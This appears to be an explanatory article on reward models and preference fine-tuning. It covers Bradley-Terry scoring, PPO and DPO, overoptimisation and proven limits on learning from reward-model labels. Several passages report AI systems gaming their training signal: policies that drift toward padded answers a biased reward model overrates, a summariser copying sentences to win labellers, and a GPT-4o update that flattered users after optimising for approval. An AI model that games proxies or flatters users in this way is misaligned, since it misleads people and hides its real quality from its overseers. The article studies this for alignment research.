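# Whether fine-tuning can exceed the performance ceiling set by the reward model that labelled its data

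## Reward models, preference data and what a ceiling means

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every text that might follow it. Sampling from those probabilities produces a response. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a far smaller set of examples, chosen to make its responses useful. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because training changes its probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

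Much of this fine-tuning uses comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The labeller is the person or model that decides between them. People are slow and cost money, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score each response by predicting how much people would prefer it, and use the scores to label the pairs. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides current fine-tuning into imitation of good responses, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models are used mostly in preference fine-tuning, where usually no program can check the answers.

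Reward models make mistakes, so a policy that already earns nearly the highest scores its reward model gives may not have gained everything it can from preference training. Whether other preference data could still improve it depends on which ceiling is meant, and people use the word "ceiling" for at least three different things.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their qualities:

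$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two equally good responses each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score $r$. They run the model on both responses in each pair and adjust its parameters to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))$ over all pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that this is logistic regression on differences in score.

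The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions. The scale therefore has no natural zero or top, and developers set the zero by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. A raw score of 4 means little by itself, and a response can be "near the top of the scale" only relative to the scores that other possible responses to the same prompt would get.

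Developers can then label a new pair by drawing two responses to a new prompt, scoring both with the reward model, and marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. Some ask a general-purpose language model to judge instead. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, such judges do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models but are cheaper to set up.

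The labels inherit the reward model's errors, some of which are systematic and so don't average out. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data, it agreed with human labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). By that measure it was about as good as a person. But when they tested it on summaries that someone had improved by making them shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was biased towards longer summaries, and a policy trained on its labels would tend to pick up the same bias. Errors of this kind are hard to rule out because the comparisons determine the scores only for the sorts of response they cover.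 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

The true reward of a response is the quality we actually want. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training optimises instead of the true reward.

### What training does with the labels

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a policy to imitate given responses. With preference pairs, the simplest version imitates the chosen responses and discards the rejected ones, so training does not directly lower the probability of a bad response.

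Best-of-n draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the policy unchanged. Training the policy to imitate the selected responses is called rejection sampling, which Meta used for the early versions of its Llama 2 chat models.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. It uses no preference pairs at this stage, since they were used earlier to fit the reward model.

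If the proxy reward is all that counts, PPO tends to end in strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and later work has largely kept it. For one prompt, with starting policy $\pi_0$ and trained policy $\pi$, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

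The left-hand sum is the mean proxy reward. The right-hand sum is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting one, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy puts more weight on responses that were rare under the starting policy. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, and it also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single response.

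This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest at $\pi=\pi^*$.

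A response that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero whatever its score, so this kind of training can only reweight responses the policy could already produce. A long response may still start with a tiny probability and become common after training. The formula does not include the true reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from running the formula backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward and got $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. The term with $Z$ is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one subtracts. One can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss where the scores used to stand:

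$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{chosen}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no reward model during training, though a reward model may well have labelled the pairs. In that case DPO uses the ranking and ignores the size of the gap, so a pair with scores of 2.9 and 3.0 counts as much as a pair with scores of 0 and 3. Its optimum matches the formula above only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry frequencies, which they do not if the higher-scoring response is always labelled as chosen.

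In theory, then, these training methods have much the same target policy. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, add that the methods would reach it only with data covering every response and unlimited computation. When data and computation are limited, the choice of method matters, and so does the choice of responses to compare.

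### Three answers, three ceilings

A toy case with one prompt and three possible answers can distinguish the ceilings. Answer A is wrong, B is right and brief, and C is right but padded. The starting policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 1, 3 and 2. The reward model overrates length, as the one for Reddit summaries did, so it gives them proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

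Putting these numbers into the formula for the optimal policy, and lowering the penalty step by step, gives the following.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.35 | 2.11 |
| 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 2.60 | 2.14 |
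| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.05 |
| towards 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The proxy reward climbs to 3, while the true reward rises from 1.8 to about 2.14, at a β of roughly 0.7, and then falls to 2.0. Early on, nearly all the gain comes from taking probability away from A, the worst answer by either measure. Once A has almost gone, the proxy reward can only rise further by moving probability from B to C, which the reward model wrongly scores above B. Researchers call this late stage overoptimisation and have measured curves of the same shape on real language models.

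The score ceiling is the highest proxy reward the policy can reach, here 3. The quality ceiling is the highest true reward it reaches at any point while training optimises the proxy, here 2.14. The best true reward available is a separate quantity. It is also 3, but the policy would have to answer B every time to reach it. A policy at the score ceiling has a lower true reward than one that stopped training earlier, at the quality ceiling.

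The quality ceiling depends on both the reward model and the method. With the same starting policy and the same faulty scores, best-of-n reaches its highest mean true reward, 2.28, at n = 4 and falls to 2.11 by n = 10. Best-of-4 beats the penalised optimum because it removes A faster while leaving more of B. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that best-of-n approaches the penalised optimum asymptotically for bounded rewards, under some regularity conditions. With three answers and a small n, however, the two differ clearly.

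People also use "ceiling" for the quality of the best responses in the training data. It is a reasonable first guess that a model trained purely by imitation cannot outdo its examples, but a model trained on comparisons can, even in the toy case. Suppose the comparisons behind the reward model involved only A and C, and the reward model scored B by generalising from them. The best response in the data then has a true reward of 2, but the policy at a β of 0.67 averages a true reward of 2.14, with its proxy reward still well below the score ceiling of 3. If the data did contain B, the policy that always answers C would reach the score ceiling, but its true reward would be one point below that of B, the best response in the data.

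Something like the first of these happened in the 2020 work on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues started from policies that imitated the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. After PPO, human labellers preferred the output of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a policy ten times larger that had only imitated them. This was a low bar, since the users' summaries were hardly the best that anyone could write. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert cites three more recent open recipes, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, as similar cases in which DPO brought broad gains over the SFT version.

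By definition, optimising the same proxy by the same method cannot lift a policy above the quality ceiling, but training with different labels can. The policy in the table at a β of 0.3 answers C 95% of the time and has a proxy reward of 2.94. If we train it again with the same penalty, measured from this new starting point, and use the true rewards instead of the proxy, the formula gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4. The mean true reward rises to 2.60, far above the old quality ceiling, while the proxy reward falls to 2.40.

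This second round of training depends on the policy still answering B one time in twenty, which matters for real experiments. About one in ten random pairs of its answers sets B against C, and only those pairs provide the correction. The original reward model would label all of them the wrong way round. If the policy always answered C, its own answers would contain no such pairs, and B would have to come from another source.

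### Telling how near the ceiling is

Developers can't list every response a real policy might give, so they estimate its distance from the score ceiling by sampling. They usually measure how much best-of-n still adds under the same reward model. To do this, they draw n responses to each prompt from the trained policy, take the highest score, average over prompts, and compare the result with the average score of a single response. In the toy case, best-of-4 adds 0.83 to the proxy reward of the starting policy, 0.39 at a β of 0.67, and 0.06 at a β of 0.3. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models of that name, plots the highest and median scores among up to 100 samples per prompt and treats the gap between them as the potential gain from rejection sampling.

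The test covers only responses that the policy gives, so a policy that answered A every time would also show no headroom, at a proxy reward of 1. The temperature, a setting that controls how varied the samples are, also affects the result. Meta's team found that after reinforcement learning the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples had moved to between 1.2 and 1.3, so testing at a lower temperature out of habit could understate the remaining headroom. A small gap is good evidence that more of the same training will add little, but weaker evidence that no higher-scoring response exists. Adding responses from other models to the pool would strengthen the evidence for the second conclusion.

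Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap more directly. In one experiment they knew the reward function, so they drew many continuations from the starting policy, reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$, and estimated the optimal policy's reward at each KL divergence. After two million training samples PPO was still clearly short of that optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. The method breaks down at large divergences, where the responses the optimal policy favours are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. A policy can also stall below its score ceiling for reasons unrelated to the reward model's accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning, where the spread of its scores also matters.

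Training raises the proxy reward by design, so a higher proxy reward shows that the optimiser works but is little evidence of better quality. Testing on new prompts does not help if the same reward model scores the answers, because its scoring is still flawed. Lambert uses this point to distinguish overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, while an overoptimised model still does well on new examples, but at the wrong task. Evidence of a real gain has to come from a source that played no part in the training signal, such as human judges, a separately trained reward model, or problems with known answers.

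Meta's team used several such checks. They suspected that their reward model would favour their own policy, so they also asked GPT-4 to compare it with ChatGPT. Their latest model still won more than 60% of the time, but by a smaller margin than under their reward model. When human raters compared the largest version with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts, it won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. The prompts differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the margin shrank as the judge became further removed from the training signal.

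Human evaluation may not be independent of the training signal either. Ziegler and colleagues hired labellers to train a reward model for summaries, then had labellers from the same company judge the results. The labellers preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the policy was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. Labellers in a hurry had probably rewarded copying because copied sentences are usually accurate and copying is quick to check for. Ziegler and colleagues called this way of evaluating "perilous". A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labellers far more closely, until labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

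The same problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. According to Lambert, the training had included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the others. The update did well on OpenAI's standard benchmarks. Users in trial comparisons also preferred it, unsurprisingly, since the training had optimised for user approval. Some expert testers said the model felt off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

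## Limits proved for learning from a reward model's labels

A reward model can label new pairs at almost no cost, so a developer might hope to keep improving a policy simply by labelling more of them. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits that hope. Suppose a quantity $L$ depends on another quantity $R$ only through a third, $\hat r$. Then

$$I(R;L)\le I(R;\hat r)$$

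where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the reward model and $L$ the labels. Computing a label takes only the reward model and the two responses, so the labels contain no information about the true reward beyond what the reward model already contains. In the toy case, where the reward model overrated padding, ten million pairs of B against C would all get the same wrong label.

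*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to the earlier step of training the reward model. All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons it was fitted to and the language model it was built from. A policy trained directly on those comparisons, starting from the same language model, has access to the same information.

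The inequality covers only the labels, but a preference pair also contains two responses. If a stronger model or a careful person wrote them, the policy can learn from their text regardless of the labels. The policy also has knowledge from pretraining that the reward model may lack, and there are proofs that, under some conditions, a student model can become more accurate than the model that labelled its data.

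With unlimited data one can say more. Suppose the reward model labels pairs at random with the Bradley-Terry frequencies of its scores. Take a pair whose scores differ by $g$, and let $d$ be the gap that the policy itself implies, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The average loss on this pair is

$$-\sigma(g)\log\sigma(d)-\sigma(-g)\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest at $d=g$. A policy that can represent any distribution can meet this condition on every pair at once, so it makes no difference to the optimum how often each pair occurs. If the pairs link all the responses, directly or through chains of comparisons, exactly one policy meets it, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the reward model's scores. Easy pairs, hard pairs and pairs from other models all lead to that policy. If the higher-scoring response always wins, as in most practice, the loss has no finite minimum, and with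 every pair covered training pushes the policy towards always giving the top-scoring response. The true reward plays no part in either result.

When new pairs from the same reward model improve a policy that already scores near the top, one of these conditions must have failed. Earlier training may have missed some responses, used too little data or stopped too early, or the policy may be unable to represent the optimum. All of these are common, so the unlimited-data result is a weak guide to any particular experiment.

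### How much a given number of comparisons can add

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit for finite datasets that depends on their size. The paper models a large set of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ measures how much the candidate answers to different prompts overlap. The dataset consists of $M$ pairs of responses, chosen in advance without looking at their rewards. The pairs are then labelled using the true reward, either exactly or with Bradley-Terry noise.

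The starting policy chooses among the candidates without any information about their rewards, so its mean reward is $\mu$. The trained policy may use the labels in any way at all, provided that its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$. Its gain in mean true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two terms separately. For the KL term, let $R_J$ be the true reward of the response the policy picks. Under the starting policy $R_J$ is normally distributed, so $\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{t(R_J-\mu)}$ is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. A standard inequality bounds the mean of any function $f$ under a distribution $P$ by using a second distribution $Q$:

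$$\mathbb{E}_P f\le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q e^f$$

Let $P$ be the trained policy, $Q$ the starting policy and $f=t(R_J-\mu)$. Then $t\Delta\le K+t^2\sigma^2/2$, so $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the data term, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The labels are uninformative about every other response, whose expected reward stays at $\mu$. The policy can therefore gain no more than it would by picking the best candidate among the compared responses, or by settling for a gain of zero if none of them beats $\mu$. Call that best gain $Z$. On average at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are candidates, and adding up their contributions gives

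$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ}\le 1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Since $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}Z}\le\mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ}$, taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}Z\le\log(1+2pM)/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}Z\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. This half would hold even if the learner knew the exact true reward of every compared response.

The data term grows as the square root of a logarithm, so adding data is a slow way to improve. With $p=1$, the most favourable case, the term is $3.77\sigma$ for 600 comparisons, $5.16\sigma$ for 300,000 and $5.59\sigma$ for 3 million. The increase from 300,000 to 3 million adds only $0.43\sigma$, and doubling the term's value at 300,000 would take more than $10^{22}$ comparisons.

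Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, with exact labels, gives their full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked candidate it can reach within its KL budget. For large budgets the guaranteed gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit. With noisy labels the upper limit is unchanged, and the asymptotic guarantee is the same because the labelling errors average out over each response's many comparisons.

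With 300,000 exact comparisons and $p=1$, this design ranks 774 responses, the best of which is on average about $3.2\sigma$ above the mean. A knockout tournament with the same number of comparisons would find the best of 300,001 responses, about $4.6\sigma$ above the mean. So the choice of pairs can matter a good deal, even when the reward scale and the number of labels are fixed. The theorem does not cover tournaments, because it requires the pairs to be fixed in advance and each round of a tournament depends on earlier results. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

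The theorem also suggests a KL budget of roughly $\log(pM)$. A much smaller budget leaves some of the data unused, while a much larger one lets the policy move further than the comparisons can guide it, which risks overoptimisation. This fits the simulations of Gao and colleagues (2023), in which true reward first rose roughly as $\sqrt K$ and later fell.

### Testing the theorem on language models

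To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They grouped these into 300 pairs per prompt, which the large reward model labelled. They then trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the labelled pairs.

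They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest true reward reached at any n, which is that proxy's quality ceiling. They repeated this with the exponential reweighting that defines the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy in either procedure.

With exact labels, a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks closely. It explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy under best-of-n, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, it explained 97.2%. When Bradley-Terry noise flipped a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96% for the two smaller proxies.

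This is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, and weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy with exact labels, and slightly more than the predicted form did with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two curves are hard to tell apart over that range. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The researchers added data by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

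The experiment also does not test the constants in the formula, because $a$ and $b$ were free parameters. By the usual formula, the best of 8,192 responses is at a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats from the starting policy, which allows a gain of at most $4.0\sigma$. With $p=1$, this is the tighter of the two limits once $M$ passes about 1,500, yet the peaks kept rising with $M$ far beyond that point. The data must have been helping in a way that the $p=1$ limit does not describe, most likely by making the proxy's scores more accurate on prompts outside its training data.

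### Where the theorem's assumptions give way

Taken literally, the theorem implies that the experiment should have shown almost no gain. None of the test prompts occurred in training, few of the responses to them can have occurred in the comparisons, and the mathematical model assumes that comparisons give no information about any other response. Real reward models generalise, so a comparison between two summaries can train a model to penalise invented facts in summaries of other texts. Aouad and colleagues account for this through $p$, which they describe as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. With this interpretation, the theorem can still explain the shape of the curve, but nobody can look up $p$ for a real dataset and compute the ceiling.

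The assumption about the starting policy is false for any modern language model, which gives good answers far more often than chance would. The KL term still holds, because its proof assumes a normal distribution only for the rewards of the starting policy's own responses. One can therefore measure the gain from that policy's average reward and take $\sigma$ to be the spread of rewards among its responses. A policy near its score ceiling often gives much the same response every time, so its $\sigma$ is small and the same KL divergence allows less improvement. The normal distribution is only approximate. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the true rewards were skewed towards low scores, with a shorter tail at the top.

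The data term depends much more on the starting assumptions. If the learner starts with good estimates of which uncompared responses are better, their expected rewards no longer all equal $\mu$, and the proof fails. A few comparisons might then be enough to train a model to use those of its existing abilities that people want.

When a reward model labels the data, the theorem's most important assumption is that the labels come from the true reward. The labels can contain noise but no systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. The theorem therefore limits what one can learn from a given number of unbiased comparisons, and does not describe the harm a biased labeller does.

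The limit extends to a biased labeller in a simple case. Suppose the reward model's scores and the true rewards are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and the policy learns about the true reward only through labels based on those scores. A response that scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean then has an expected true reward $\rho\sigma z$ above the mean, so the limit is multiplied by $\rho$. At 300,000 comparisons with $p=1$ and no limit on KL divergence, a correlation of 0.7 allows a gain of up to $3.61\sigma$. Ten times as many labels from the same reward model raise the limit by $0.30\sigma$, while switching to a reward model with a correlation of 0.9 raises it by $1.03\sigma$ with no extra labels. These are upper limits, so actual gains may be smaller, and a constant correlation is optimistic for a reward model under heavy optimisation. But the comparison suggests that a developer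 who has labelled plenty of data should consider a better reward model before buying more labels.

### Why a route through a reward model can still win

Labelling new responses with a reward model often works, which is odd if it adds no information about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues compare DPO with the two-stage method that uses a reward model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They prove that the two methods produce exactly the same policies in one idealised case.

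The proof treats a policy as a kind of reward model that scores each response by the logarithm of its probability. If the separate reward model comes from exactly this family, fitting it and fitting the policy minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they have the same solutions. The target of the reinforcement learning stage is the policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$, which the direct method has already found. The version with a starting policy and a KL penalty also assumes that the policy family contains the best solutions overall. The equality holds for a dataset of any size and coverage, but it requires perfect optimisation.

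Their experiments gave a different result. They trained policies and reward models of the same size, from the same starting model, on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. They used the DPO loss throughout, so the offline and online methods differed only in their training data. The offline method trained on the human comparisons. The online method sampled 25 responses per prompt from the policy, scored them with the reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

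A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates for models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT policy | 56.1% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% |

The most relevant result is in the last row, where a policy that had already trained on the human comparisons gained almost ten points from labels based on the same comparisons. A second pass over the original data gained only 2.5. At 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO raised the offline policy from 54.9% to 59.4%. The online policy also did better when Swamy and colleagues measured the training objective directly, which avoids any bias GPT-4o might have as a judge towards the online policies' style.

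The data-processing inequality holds, but it measures only information, not how hard that information is to use. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but someone who has just read them will lose to anyone with practice. Swamy and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with preferences when judging a response is simpler than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap.

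In Swamy and colleagues' account, a neural network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even if its architecture could represent both. Human comparisons are then enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning finds a policy that is optimal for it. Together, these two stages search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO searches all policies with the same amount of data, so it can end up with one that fits the comparisons for the wrong reasons. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF is equivalent to fitting the data within the smaller set of policies, if that set contains the policies the second stage needs. The claim that the true reward is simple enough is a hypothesis about the task and has to be tested.

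In best-of-n sampling of summaries, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 6.9 billion, even when judging the responses of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. A larger policy did help, so judging these summaries seems to need a smaller model than writing them. Two other tests used tasks chosen to avoid this gap between judging and writing. In one, the policy had to summarise each post in two words, which left little to plan, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward counted how many words of a summary appeared, in order, in a hidden human-written summary. Online DPO lowered this score slightly, from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

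Both results fit the hypothesis, but the second has a simpler explanation. No reward model could have learned the hidden summaries of new posts, so its labels were probably poor. Poor labels would explain the lack of improvement whether or not judging was easier than writing. The two-word test is easier to interpret, although it used GPT-4o both to label the data and to evaluate the results. All of these experiments used small models to write short summaries. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on long tasks that require planning, where the gap in difficulty between judging and writing should be wider.

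Adding the prompts from the SFT data nearly tripled the training set for online DPO, with the same reward model doing the labelling. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller policy and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. A reward model's labels may thus still improve a policy that has trained only on the original comparisons, while a much larger supply of similar prompts adds little once the policy has trained on a round of those labels.

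If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should eventually vanish as human comparisons accumulate, because enough data would determine the policy directly. The first version of the paper found no sign of this within the available data, as the online policy's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points while the training set grew. The later version reports smaller leads of about six points on the full dataset at both model sizes.

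### When a model cannot represent the right answer

The equality between RLHF and DPO depends on what each model can represent. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when one or both models are misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting gives the right answer. They assume perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons labelled by the true reward, and they judge a policy by its mean true reward minus the KL penalty.

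| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF reaches the best policy available; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if the two can represent the same reward functions; otherwise either can win |

The main example has three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The first two each have a true reward of 2, say, and the third has a reward of 0. The starting policy gives all three equally often. The probability of $a_3$ must always be the geometric mean of the other two probabilities. The policy can therefore give the three responses probabilities in the ratio 10 to 0.1 to 1, for example, but it can't make $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally likely without making $a_3$ just as likely.

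RLHF learns the rewards exactly and then, if the KL penalty is small, moves nearly all the probability to $a_1$ or to $a_2$, which makes $a_3$ rare. DPO fits all the comparisons together. Pairs of $a_1$ and $a_3$ shift the policy towards $a_1$, but pairs of $a_2$ and $a_3$ shift it equally towards $a_2$, and the two effects cancel. DPO therefore leaves the policy where it started, with a mean true reward of 1.33, however many comparisons it is trained on.

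The example also shows that the choice of pairs can matter even with a single labeller and unlimited data. Training only on pairs of $a_1$ and $a_3$ removes the pairs that pull the policy away from $a_1$. With $\beta=0.5$, the DPO solution then gives $a_1$ about 98% of the time, and the mean true reward rises to 1.96. Earlier, the frequency of each pair did not affect the optimum because the policy could match every gap at once. This policy cannot, so the mixture of pairs determines which errors it makes.

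If the reward model has the corresponding limitation and the policy has none, the result is reversed. The best that a reward model can do when it must score $a_3$ halfway between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is give all three the same score. Reinforcement learning on equal scores leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward model and the policy are misspecified in the same way. Unlike in Swamy and colleagues' version of online DPO, the labels on the new responses come from the true preferences. The advantage comes from having fresh, correct labels on the responses that the policy now gives, so the example does not show that a fixed, faulty reward model could achieve the same by labelling more pairs. Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which only the policy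 is misspecified, and there online DPO reaches the same poor solution as offline DPO even with fresh true labels.

Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical example of the advantage that Swamy and colleagues proposed for finite data. A response consists of two words, and the reward of the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can be fitted by searching for those few features. The policy chooses the first word before the second, so its probabilities for the first must depend on what is likely to follow, which can make the function it has to learn depend on all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a practical method of fitting the reward model has a squared error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while the error of the policy's implied reward is at least about $d/n$.

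With $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $n=2{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the reward model's bound is 0.19 and $d/n$ is 0.50. But $d/n$ falls faster as $n$ grows, so beyond about 14,500 comparisons the two bounds no longer prove that the reward model has an advantage. A slower method, which searches over every choice of $k$ features, has an error of about $k\log d/n$ and keeps the advantage at any sample size.

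Shi and colleagues tested the prediction with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and overall quality. A separate reward model learned the preferences better than the one implied by DPO, especially when there were few comparisons. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the test on larger models.

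## Proofs that a student can be more accurate than its labeller

A reward model's labels contain no more information about the true reward than the reward model does. But a student also has its own pretraining and design, and several proofs show how it can be more accurate than its labeller. Most of these proofs are about students that predict labels or numbers, so applying them to a policy that writes responses takes at least one more step.

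### Averaging out independent errors

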